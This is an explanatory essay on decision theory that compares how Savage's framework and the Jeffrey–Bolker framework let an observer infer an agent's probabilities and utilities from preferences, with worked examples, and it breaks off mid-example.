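# Inferring the preferences of humans and AI agents: Savage's framework and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework compared

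## What does it mean to represent an agent's preferences as expected utility?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. Much of the theory goes from beliefs and desires to choices, but an observer can also use it to infer beliefs and desires from choices. The observer watches an agent choose, or asks it which of two things it would rather have, and tries to work out how likely the agent thinks various events are and how much it wants various results. Economists do this with consumers, and researchers now do it with AI systems. Their main tools are representation theorems, which connect patterns of preference with numbers that represent belief and desire.

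An expected utility representation starts from a preference relation, which is the agent's ranking of a set of objects called the preference domain. The classic theorems all assume that this ranking is complete (for any two objects in the domain, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A).

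Here, a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the agent thinks something is, and a utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She thinks it 50% likely that the boat is seaworthy. Her utilities are 200 for a year aboard without storm damage, 20 for a year aboard with damage, and 100 for staying at home. The expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than the 100 for staying at home, so she should go.

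An observer sees only her preference for the boat and must infer her probabilities and utilities from it. The numbers above fit that preference, but with the same utilities, so does any probability of seaworthiness above 4/9. A probability of 0.3 also fits if she minds storm damage less and gives the damaged boat a utility of 70, since the expected utility of going is then 109. From this one choice, the observer cannot tell whether she is fairly confident the boat is seaworthy and dreads damage, or is pessimistic and minds damage less.

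Further comparisons rule out some of these combinations. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one object to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Such a theorem usually comes with a uniqueness result, which shows how many different pairs of functions would still fit if we knew all of the agent's preferences.

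### When the probabilities are given

The simplest case is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield each of several prizes with a stated probability. Besides completeness and transitivity, it requires two axioms. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with some probability and a third prize C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with the same probability and C otherwise.

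The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three ascending numbers can represent that ranking, but they don't measure how strong each preference is, so they can't be used to weigh risks. To measure strength, the observer offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varies the odds until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

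The observer chose the utilities 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. If he had chosen 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and the new numbers would represent exactly the same preferences, since each is four times the old one plus one. In general, if a function u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function on the same outcomes does. Utility is therefore said to be "unique up to a positive affine transformation". Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in their zero and in the size of a degree. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the three cities but puts Bangkok at 9/16, below the lottery's expected utility of 3/4, which contradicts the observed indifference.

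Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But it makes no sense to call Cardiff five times as good as Amsterdam, because that is true on only one of the scales. The observer also cannot use these utilities to compare two people. Two travellers may rank every lottery identically even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

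Some rankings cannot be represented as expected utility. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known exception in 1953, and the encyclopedia gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. If they maximized expected utility, the first preference would mean that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second that it is smaller. No utility function can satisfy both inequalities. An observer who sees this pattern has to conclude either that the person violates Independence or that the dollar amounts leave out something the person cares about, such as the regret of ending with nothing after turning down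 a certainty.

### When the observer must infer the probabilities too

Outside casinos, options rarely come with agreed odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge whether they apply that day, and her choice depends on that judgment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can accommodate such personal probabilities, as Thoma points out, but only if the observer already knows them.

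Guessing an agent's probabilities is risky because an error about her beliefs can lead to an error about her desires. Say the would-be sailor is indifferent between the boat and her home town, and the observer fixes the utility scale at 200 for the undamaged boat and 20 for the damaged one. If he assumes she thinks the boat is equally likely to be damaged or undamaged, he will assign her home town a utility of 110. But if her probability that the boat is seaworthy is 0.3, the correct utility is 74.

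In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that preferences can also reveal beliefs. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes a method in which an observer offers a subject a choice between two bets on a coin, one that pays a prize on heads and one that pays the same prize on tails. Suppose the subject doesn't care which side comes up, apart from the prize. If she is indifferent between the bets, she gives each side a probability of 0.5. If she prefers the bet on heads, she thinks heads is more likely. This inference depends on the assumption that the prize is worth as much to her when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails.

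Two later theories developed this idea into complete representation theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage published his in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a rival theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory in papers of 1966 and 1967, so the theory is named after both of them.

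Savage's agent ranks acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and a state is a way things might be that the agent cannot control. In Savage's example, a cook has five eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is bad. The value of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · u(f(s)), where P is the agent's probability function and u is its utility function. Savage derived both P and u from the agent's preferences among acts, provided those preferences satisfy his axioms.

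Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, and acts are the propositions she can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that the proposition is true. In symbols, Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | A) · Des(Aᵢ), where the Aᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for A to be true that together exhaust it. If A is "I live on the boat", the agent uses the probability that the boat is seaworthy given that she lives on it, which may differ from the probability she would otherwise assign. Bolker's axioms also yield a probability function and a desirability function, but they determine them less uniquely than Savage's axioms determine probability and utility.

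### Advising, predicting and inferring

A representation can help an agent decide, as when the sailor compares 110 with 100. It can help an economist predict, for example, how demand for insurance will respond to its price. It can also serve as evidence of what the agent believes and wants, which is what Ramsey sought. Philosophers call this the interpretive use, and it is the subject here. Any representation that fits is enough to predict choices within the domain, but fit alone doesn't show whether the sailor is confident or pessimistic.

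According to Thoma, the inference requires not only the theorem but also that the agent's choices mostly reflect its preferences, that those preferences mostly obey the axioms, and that the resulting numbers correspond to the agent's real beliefs and desires. If an agent sometimes violates the axioms, Buchak suggests inferring its attitudes from the closest set of preferences that obeys them. For example, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home before a near-certain downpour, still counts as preferring carrying an umbrella to getting wet.

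It is harder to show that the numbers correspond to something in the agent's mind, because expected utility is never the only formula that fits the agent's preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses several alternatives, including one from the philosopher Lyle Zynda. His formula replaces every probability p with 9p + 1, and each outcome contributes its utility times this new number, minus the utility. In the boat example, both states now get 5.5 instead of 0.5, and the options score 990 and 900 instead of 110 and 100. All preferences stay the same, but the numbers for belief no longer obey the laws of probability.

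Constructivists hold that probabilities and utilities are only a convenient summary of preferences, so they don't need to choose between descriptions that fit the same preferences. Realists think the numbers describe psychological states that help to produce the preferences, so they need some reason to favour one description over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* appeals to inference to the best explanation. If an agent chooses just as if it had certain beliefs and desires, the most likely explanation is that it has them. This inference is a reasonable default for people, because a lot of other evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is much weaker for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

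The theorems also require a full preference ranking, whereas behaviour shows at most which available option the agent ranked highest, and only if the observer knows what the agent took its options to be. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives the example of an agent with a hundred options. To learn how it ranks the 83rd against the 84th, the observer has to consider what it would choose if only those two were available. But the agent would be startled to learn that its options were so limited, and this might change the beliefs the observer set out to discover. Elliott concludes that theorems like Savage's do not show how to get from choices to beliefs and desires at all, though he allows that small restrictions on the options may do little harm. An observer who can question the agent is better placed, provided that the agent understands the questions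 and answers sincerely.

### Frameworks, decision rules and two demands on a framework

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "decision theory", a framework and a decision rule. A framework represents an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences, and a decision rule uses that representation to select an act. Jeffrey's framework goes naturally with evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability, but it can also accommodate causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would bring about.

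A smoker might believe that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. A simple evidential calculation makes smoking less desirable because it is evidence that she will get cancer, while a causal calculation ignores this correlation. If she quits although she enjoys smoking, an observer will therefore draw different conclusions about her beliefs depending on which rule he thinks she follows, even within the same framework.

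In a February 2025 post, Herrmann and colleagues start from the idea that an agent is a physical system within the world it reasons about, and they propose two conditions on what a framework should express. Richness requires the model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen" or a statement about its own future degree of belief. Austerity requires the model to contain only events the agent thinks are possible, which formally means excluding events of probability zero, so the agent never has to rank something it is certain cannot happen.

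Richness and austerity don't test whether an agent has good judgment. In their replies to readers, Herrmann and colleagues say that richness concerns the beliefs an agent actually forms, however ill-founded, not those it ought to form. They accept that austerity, in its strong form, excludes some reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. They would recast much of that reasoning as a lesson for the future, so that "I should have entered the other room" becomes advice for the next time the agent chooses between two rooms. The exclusion is a more immediate problem for an observer, because hypothetical questions are a standard way to elicit preferences, and some of them concern things the respondent is sure will never happen.

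Economists and many philosophers also call a preference domain "rich" when it has a great many members. Savage's theory is very rich in that sense, because its domain contains every possible assignment of consequences to states, but it is not rich by Herrmann and colleagues' definition, because the agent has no probabilities for its own acts. Here "richness" always has Herrmann and colleagues' meaning, and "broad" describes a preference domain with many members.

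## What must an agent reveal for Savage's theorem to apply?

Savage's theorem recovers an agent's probabilities and utilities from a single ranking of acts. The ranking must satisfy seven postulates and cover far more acts than the agent could perform. Most objections to using the theorem for inference concern those extra acts.

### States, consequences and acts

Savage's agent ranks acts, which assign a consequence to every state in S, the set of all states of the world. Exactly one state is true, and the agent doesn't know which. A consequence is anything that could happen to the agent and that it cares about. An event is a set of states. For example, "the sixth egg is good" is the set of all states in which the sixth egg is good.

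Savage gives his cook three options for the sixth egg:

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

A real cook would use his beliefs and tastes to rank these acts. If he is confident that the egg is good and hates washing up, he will use the bowl. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that the theorem instead derives the beliefs and tastes from the ranking. A ranking of only three acts, like the sailor's single choice, is consistent with too many combinations of beliefs and tastes, so Savage adds more acts.

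The agent's rankings of constant acts and two-valued acts matter most. A constant act has the same consequence in every state, and a two-valued act is a bet that yields one consequence if some event occurs and another if it doesn't. As *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains, the ranking of constant acts reveals the agent's preferences among consequences, and the ranking of two-valued acts reveals its beliefs about the states.

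### The seven postulates

Let f ≽ g mean that the agent likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g that it strictly prefers f, and f ~ g that it is indifferent.

P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, which gives every act a place in a single order.

P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that an agent's preference between two acts not depend on states in which the acts have the same consequence. Suppose f and g agree outside an event E, and f′ and g′ are the acts obtained by replacing their shared consequences outside E with any others, again the same for both. Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this with a race between horses A, B and C. Someone who would rather have $100 if A wins than $100 if B wins must also prefer "$100 if A or C wins" to "$100 if B or C wins", because both new bets pay the same if C wins. P2 lets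 an observer speak of the agent's preferences "given E" and evaluate an act one event at a time. The preferences Allais described violate P2.

P3 requires the agent to rank consequences the same way whatever the state. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event. For any consequences x and y and any event E that is not null, the agent must prefer x to y given E exactly when it prefers getting x for certain to getting y for certain. Savage's theorem assigns null events probability zero. Events are normally null because the agent is sure they won't happen, but Pawitan and Lee mention a man who doesn't care what becomes of his money after he dies. His own death is a null event for him, so an observer who applied the theorem mechanically would conclude that the man is certain he will survive.

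P4 requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prizes. Let x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′. If the agent prefers a bet that gives x if event A occurs and y otherwise to one that gives x if event B occurs and y otherwise, it must have the same preference when x′ and y′ replace x and y. For example, someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B for a $100 prize should still choose horse A when the prize is $200. Without P4, a preference between two bets might reflect the prizes as well as how likely the agent thinks the events are.

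P5 requires the agent to strictly prefer some act f to some act g. An agent that was indifferent between all acts might still think rain more likely than snow, but its preferences between bets would not reveal this.

P6 rules out consequences so good or bad that even a tiny chance of them would reverse a preference. If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x, we can divide S into finitely many events such that changing f or g to yield x on any one of these events leaves f ≻ g. This requires events of arbitrarily small probability and therefore infinitely many states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coin tosses can supply such events, because we can split any event by whether a coin lands heads, then split it again by a second toss, and so on.

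P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If the agent, given B, likes every consequence that g yields in B at least as much as it likes f, then g ≽ f given B, and the same holds with the preferences reversed. Pawitan and Lee note that P7 makes P3 redundant.

Some of these postulates are not requirements of rationality. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, reports that the philosopher Patrick Suppes classed P5 and P6 as structural, meaning that the proof needs them but a sensible agent might violate them. The philosopher James Joyce would also class the completeness half of P1 as structural. An agent that distinguishes only a few states may be reasonable, but Savage's theorem does not apply to it.

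If the agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there are a probability function P on events and a utility function u on consequences such that f ≽ g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g. With infinitely many states, we calculate expected utility event by event. For an act that yields consequence xᵢ on event Eᵢ, with finitely many such events, it is

U(f) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · u(xᵢ).

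The probability function P is unique, and the utility function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. P is finitely additive, which means that the probability of a union of finitely many mutually incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. u is bounded, so the utilities of all consequences lie between two fixed numbers.

### From bets to numbers

The observer begins with any two consequences that the agent doesn't value equally, say $100 and nothing. As in Ramsey's method, an agent that would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows must think rain more likely, and P4 guarantees that other prizes would lead to the same conclusion. Repeating this for every pair of events yields an ordering of events by likelihood. P1 to P5 ensure that this ordering is complete and transitive, that no event ranks below an impossible one, and that adding the same incompatible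 event to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. For example, if the agent thinks horse A is more likely to win than horse B, it must also think "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

These properties don't guarantee that any probability function agrees with the ordering. Gaifman and Liu cite a counterexample from 1959 in which an ordering of the events formed from five states has them all, but no probability function agrees with it.

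The fine divisions of P6 let an observer measure the agent's probability for an event such as rain. Suppose the agent is indifferent between bets on any of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. Each sequence then has probability 1/8, since the eight probabilities are equal and add up to 1. If the agent prefers a bet on rain to a bet on four of the sequences, but prefers a bet on five of them to a bet on rain, its probability for rain lies between 4/8 and 5/8. A fourth toss gives 16 sequences and might narrow the interval to between 8/16 and 9/16. Ten tosses narrow it to a width of 1/1,024, and if tosses are added without limit, only one number lies in all of the intervals.

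Savage's proof doesn't assume that the agent has a coin it considers fair. Gaifman and Liu describe how Savage divides an event into two parts and a remainder, where adding the remainder to either part would make that part at least as likely as the other. He then shrinks the remainder by at least half at each step. Repeating such divisions lets him split S into as many parts as he likes, with any r + 1 of them at least as likely as any other r. These parts serve the same purpose as the coin sequences.

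With the probabilities in hand, the observer can measure utilities as he did for the three holiday destinations, except that nobody has to tell the agent the odds. He gives the best consequence utility 1 and the worst utility 0. To find the utility of some consequence B in between, he looks for an event E such that the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a bet that yields the best consequence if E occurs and the worst if it doesn't. If P(E) = 0.6, then

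u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If there is no best or worst consequence, any two of unequal value can fix the scale. Savage derived utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, while Gaifman and Liu (2015) directly use matching bets like this one in *Context-Dependent Utilities*.

The observer can now predict the cook's other preferences. Suppose the bets show that he gives the sixth egg a 0.8 chance of being good. On a scale where a six-egg omelet has utility 1 and no omelet has utility 0, he values a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash at 0.9 and a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash at 0.6. Breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.8, and breaking it into the saucer has 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so he should use the saucer. If he prefers the bowl, either he has violated a postulate or the observer has misdescribed his options.

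### Every combination of states and consequences

Savage assumes that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences. The philosopher John Broome named this the rectangular field assumption, because the functions cover every way of filling in a table of states and consequences. Savage didn't list it among his postulates, but Bradley considers it important enough to call P0.

The domain grows quickly. An act assigns a consequence to each state, so with 10 states and 5 consequences the agent must rank 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 acts. The cook's table has two states and six consequences, which makes 36 acts, although he can perform only three. Since P6 requires infinitely many states, the full theorem requires infinitely many acts. An observer doesn't have to ask about all of them, because the bets described above are enough to calculate the numbers. But the proof assumes that the agent has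 a preference between any two acts in the domain and that these preferences obey the postulates.

Many of the extra acts are very strange. One of the cook's 36 is a constant act that yields a six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu grant that he could imagine a miracle in which five good eggs and a rotten one make a good six-egg omelet, but they doubt that he could take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside his ordinary options.

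Describing consequences more carefully makes the problem of such miracles worse. Savage considers a woman who must buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit before a picnic, without knowing whether it will be held near water. Owning a racket is not a proper consequence, because its value depends on where the picnic is, which would violate P3. So Savage replaces it with something more specific, such as sitting on a beach with a useless racket while her friends swim. The corresponding good consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. But the rectangular field then includes an act that gives her this swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water.

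The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension within Savage's theory. If someone likes lemonade more on hot days, the utility of the outcome "I drink lemonade" depends on the state, which distorts the inference from bets to beliefs. The outcome "I drink lemonade in hot weather" has a stable value, but then the domain includes an act that yields that outcome when the weather is cold.

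Savage knew that no one describes consequences in complete detail. He called a decision problem that specifies everything the agent cares about a grand world, and a coarser version of it a small world. He thought his theory could apply to a small world if it resembled the grand world in certain ways. The value of each consequence must not depend on the state, and the probability of each state must not depend on the act.

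Bradley uses the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance to show how hard these two conditions are to meet. The natural states are good and poor health, and the natural consequences are amounts of income. But an amount of income may be worth more to a sick person who has to pay for help, and an insured person may take less care of her health. To meet both conditions, the observer would have to list the many circumstances that connect money with health and insurance with illness.

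This is a particular problem for an observer who wants to discover the agent's beliefs. As the encyclopedia points out, he has to choose states that the agent considers independent of its acts, so he must already know some of its beliefs. The problem is small for modest cash bets on horses or the weather, because a bettor can't affect the result and a few dollars are worth about the same to her whatever it is. It is much greater when the agent's choices affect the events the observer is asking about.

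### Ranking acts that are impossible

Herrmann and colleagues object that Savage's framework violates austerity, the condition that an agent should never have to rank what it is certain cannot happen. Their example is an act that makes a coin toss determine whether there is a nuclear attack. The agent may think that heads and a nuclear attack are each possible, but it is sure that tossing a coin won't cause an attack. The rectangular field nevertheless contains an act that yields an attack on heads and peace on tails, and another that does the reverse.

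Suppose an observer asks the agent to choose between these two acts. The agent might have no preference to report, or it might imagine a world in which coins do control missiles and say what it would prefer there. The second answer is informative only if the agent's beliefs and desires stay the same in the imagined world, and the observer can't take that for granted.

The economist Robert Aumann made a similar objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. According to Bradley, Savage replied that impossible acts serve as "something like construction lines in geometry", and that people can say whether an act would be attractive even if they can't perform it. He also suggested that consequences are ultimately experiences, which might have the same value in any state.

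Bradley is unconvinced, because even the value of an experience depends on the circumstances. He would generally rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has just died. He also considers a life insurance policy that has "the policy pays out and I am dead" as one of its consequences. The rectangular field includes an act that has this consequence in states where he is alive. Savage's analogy is a good defence of including bets that nobody happens to be offering, because a construction line that nobody has drawn could still be drawn, but it doesn't justify including an act whose description contradicts itself.

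Another defence is that the ranking is an idealization. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) attributes to Savage the view that an ideally rational agent could compare any two hypothetical decisions. It adds that this assumption is not restrictive, because we can add options to the domain without changing the agent's preferences among the original ones. Gaifman and Liu accept some idealization. Like Savage, they give the agent unlimited logical ability, and they regard ordinary hypothetical scenarios as indispensable to decision theory. But they distinguish both from the ability to treat physical impossibilities as if they were real options.

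Whether the idealization is harmless depends on how we use the theorem. Someone checking whether her own preferences are coherent only needs to find one way to extend them to the larger domain while satisfying the postulates, but an observer needs to know which extension is correct. The would-be sailor's preference for the boat over staying at home is compatible with one extension in which she thinks the boat is 50% likely to be seaworthy and another in which she thinks it is 90% likely. If she has no real preferences among the added acts, an observer who chooses an extension for her is guessing her beliefs.

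We might also try to replace awkward consequences with sums of money that the agent values equally, since money is available whether or not the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu reject this. It isn't clear what it means for a sum to be equivalent to the omelet when the cook's task is to finish making one, and much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it applies to things other than money.

The most successful reply is to prove the theorem with fewer acts, but removing only those with infinitely many consequences isn't enough. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) removes these and keeps every act with finitely many consequences, including the constant ones. The coin toss that decides whether there is a nuclear attack has only two consequences, so it remains.

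Gaifman and Liu keep P1 to P6 but require only two constant acts with unequal values. Those two acts suffice for the bets that reveal probabilities. Other consequences need only occur in the states where some act really produces them, and the observer measures their utility there. Suppose the two constant acts give the cook $20 or nothing, in both cases instead of an omelet. He gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being good. He is indifferent between these two acts:

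- a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise
- $20 if the egg is good and two coin tosses don't both land heads, and nothing otherwise

The $20 bet wins with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If $20 has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, the omelet's utility is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the cook never had to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

This version covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which Gaifman and Liu think are the only ones a theory of human decisions needs. They also show that the version works with a countable collection of events, much smaller than the one Savage's proof requires.

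Their theory removes the miracles but doesn't fully satisfy austerity, because it still lets us combine any two acts by following one if an event occurs and the other if it doesn't. For example, the cook could break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten. Each consequence is possible in its own state, but the cook can't carry out this plan without knowing whether the egg is good. The nuclear example, however, need not arise. If the state includes whether there is an attack, and none of the agent's options can change that, then combining those options won't produce a coin toss that can change it. The observer also still needs two prizes that are each worth the same to the agent in every state.

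### Acts without probabilities

Herrmann and colleagues also object that Savage's framework lacks richness. P applies only to sets of states, and an act is not a set of states, so "I choose this act" has no probability. An observer can find out how likely the cook thinks the egg is to be rotten, but not how likely he thinks he is to use the saucer.

The observer also can't learn the agent's overall probability for anything that depends on her choice. Someone deciding whether to quit smoking has beliefs about how long she will live, but her lifespan can't be part of the state, because smoking affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage would instead describe the states in terms of how her body tends to respond to smoking. From her probabilities for those states, the observer can calculate how likely she thinks she is to die before 70 if she smokes, and how likely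 if she quits. To calculate how likely she thinks it is overall, he would also need her probability that she will quit. Bradley points out that Savage measures belief only for events and desire only for consequences, whereas people have both attitudes to many of the same things. A farmer, for example, has an opinion about whether it will rain and also hopes that it will.

One reader of Herrmann and colleagues' post replied that Savage's terms are flexible enough to provide richness. On this view, an "action" is whatever the agent ranks, and a "state" is whatever determines the consequence when combined with an action, even if neither matches the ordinary meaning of the word.

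A state can include some propositions about the agent's own behaviour. Nothing the agent does now can change whether "I locked the door this morning" is true, so it can be part of a state like any other fact about the past. Propositions about the agent's present options cause problems. Suppose we add "I break the egg into the bowl" to the description of some of the cook's states. Every act must have a consequence in every state, so throwing the egg away must have a consequence in states where he breaks it into the bowl. The framework now has a probability for his choice, but only because it includes more impossible acts. It also violates the requirement that states be independent of acts, since choosing an act now settles which of these states are possible.

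Savage's theorem separates acts from states, so it can't recover any probabilities an agent has for the options it is still deciding between, however many acts the agent ranks. Gaifman and Liu's weaker theory keeps this separation, so it can't recover them either. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should have such probabilities.

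## What must an agent reveal for the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem to apply?

Jeffrey dropped Savage's separation between acts, states and consequences. "I break the egg into the bowl", "the sixth egg is rotten" and "I eat a six-egg omelet" are all propositions, and the agent can have a probability and a desirability for each. Bolker's theorem derives both from the agent's preference ranking of propositions. The ranking doesn't have to include anything she is sure won't happen, but it must include infinitely many propositions, most of which she could never choose to make true.

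### Propositions and their desirability

We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The propositions must form a Boolean algebra, which means that if the algebra contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". It therefore contains a proposition T that is true in every world, such as "it rains or it doesn't", and a proposition F that is true in none. The preference domain is the whole algebra except F.

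Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains desirability with one of Savage's own consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. Savage gives the swim a fixed utility. But a swimmer might get cramp, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. "I swim" is true if she swims without cramp or swims and gets cramp. When a proposition can be true in just two incompatible ways, A and B, Jeffrey's formula becomes

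Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose she gives probability 0.38 to swimming without cramp, which has desirability 10, and 0.02 to swimming with cramp, which has desirability −30. The desirability of the swim is then (3.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 8. Dividing by 0.4, her total probability of swimming, weights the two kinds of swim by 0.95 and 0.05, their probabilities given that she swims. Her 0.6 probability of not swimming doesn't affect the result. Des(A) can be read as how welcome the news that A is true would be.

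The swimmer's −30 for cramp is itself an average, since she might drown or reach the shore. Broome points out that in Bolker's version of the theory every proposition divides into more specific ones, so every desirability is such an average and depends on the agent's beliefs. An observer who uses Savage's theory can hope to find out what someone wants before he knows what she believes, by asking her to rank constant acts, but Jeffrey's theory has no such starting point.

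On the other hand, the observer doesn't have to find states that are independent of the agent's acts. For the smoker, Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of an early death given that she smokes, so the observer can describe her problem as she sees it. Regret is also easier to describe. "I get nothing after turning down a sure $2,400" and "I get nothing, as I probably would have anyway" are different propositions and may have different desirabilities. An observer using Savage's framework could describe both as consequences, but only by adding further impossible acts to the domain.

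### What the axioms require

Two of Bolker's requirements concern the algebra. It must be complete, which here means that it contains the disjunction ("A or B or C…") of any set of its propositions, even an infinite set. It must also be atomless, so that every proposition except F divides into two incompatible propositions, neither of which is F.

The 64 sets of die faces, including the empty set, form a complete algebra, but it is not atomless. "The die lands on three" is an atom because no proposition in the algebra divides it further. Adding a coin toss divides it into "three and heads" and "three and tails", but these are new atoms. As with Savage's P6, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an unlimited supply of coin tosses.

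*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) points out a tension between requiring the algebra to be complete and requiring it to have no atoms. The easiest way to build a complete algebra is to take every subset of some set, as with the die, but then the subsets with one member are atoms. We can satisfy both requirements with regions of a line one metre long, if we treat two regions as the same when they differ only by a set of total length zero. "The dart lands in the left third" is then a proposition in the algebra, while "The dart lands exactly at the midpoint" is the same proposition as F, because a single point has length zero.

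The other four axioms concern the ranking.

The Ordering axiom requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive, as Savage's P1 does. Herrmann and colleagues note that we can relax Ordering and still use propositions as the objects of preference.

Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose A ranks strictly between B and C, and a sequence of propositions grows or shrinks towards A. Then, from some point on, every proposition in the sequence must also rank strictly between B and C.

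Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two are incompatible. If A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and if A ~ B, then "A or B" is as good as either. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two visits. Bradley (2006) explains in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* that a prospect can turn out no better than the best way it could come true and no worse than the worst, and that an agent's attitude to it should depend on how likely she thinks each way is.

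Averaging is similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom but much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures of two prizes in any proportion the observer chooses, whereas Averaging applies to disjunctions. As Broome explains, A and B keep the probabilities the agent already gives them in a disjunction. Averaging also doesn't imply Savage's sure-thing principle, which an agent may reasonably violate if her acts affect the probabilities of the states.

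The last axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to compare probabilities.

### Which of two propositions is more likely?

Savage's observer compares probabilities by offering the same prize on different events. Jeffrey's observer has no bets to offer, so he combines propositions instead. Consider a woman waiting for a parcel:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A: it arrives on Monday | 0.3 | 2 |
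| B: it arrives on Tuesday | 0.1 | 2 |
| C: it is lost | 0.2 | 0 |
| D: it arrives on Wednesday, with a full refund for the delay | 0.1 | 5 |

The observer doesn't know these numbers. He knows only that she doesn't mind whether the parcel comes on Monday or Tuesday, and that she would hate to lose it. He asks which she would rather have true, "it arrives on Monday or is lost" or "it arrives on Tuesday or is lost". Their desirabilities are

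Des(A or C) = (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.2

Des(B or C) = (0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

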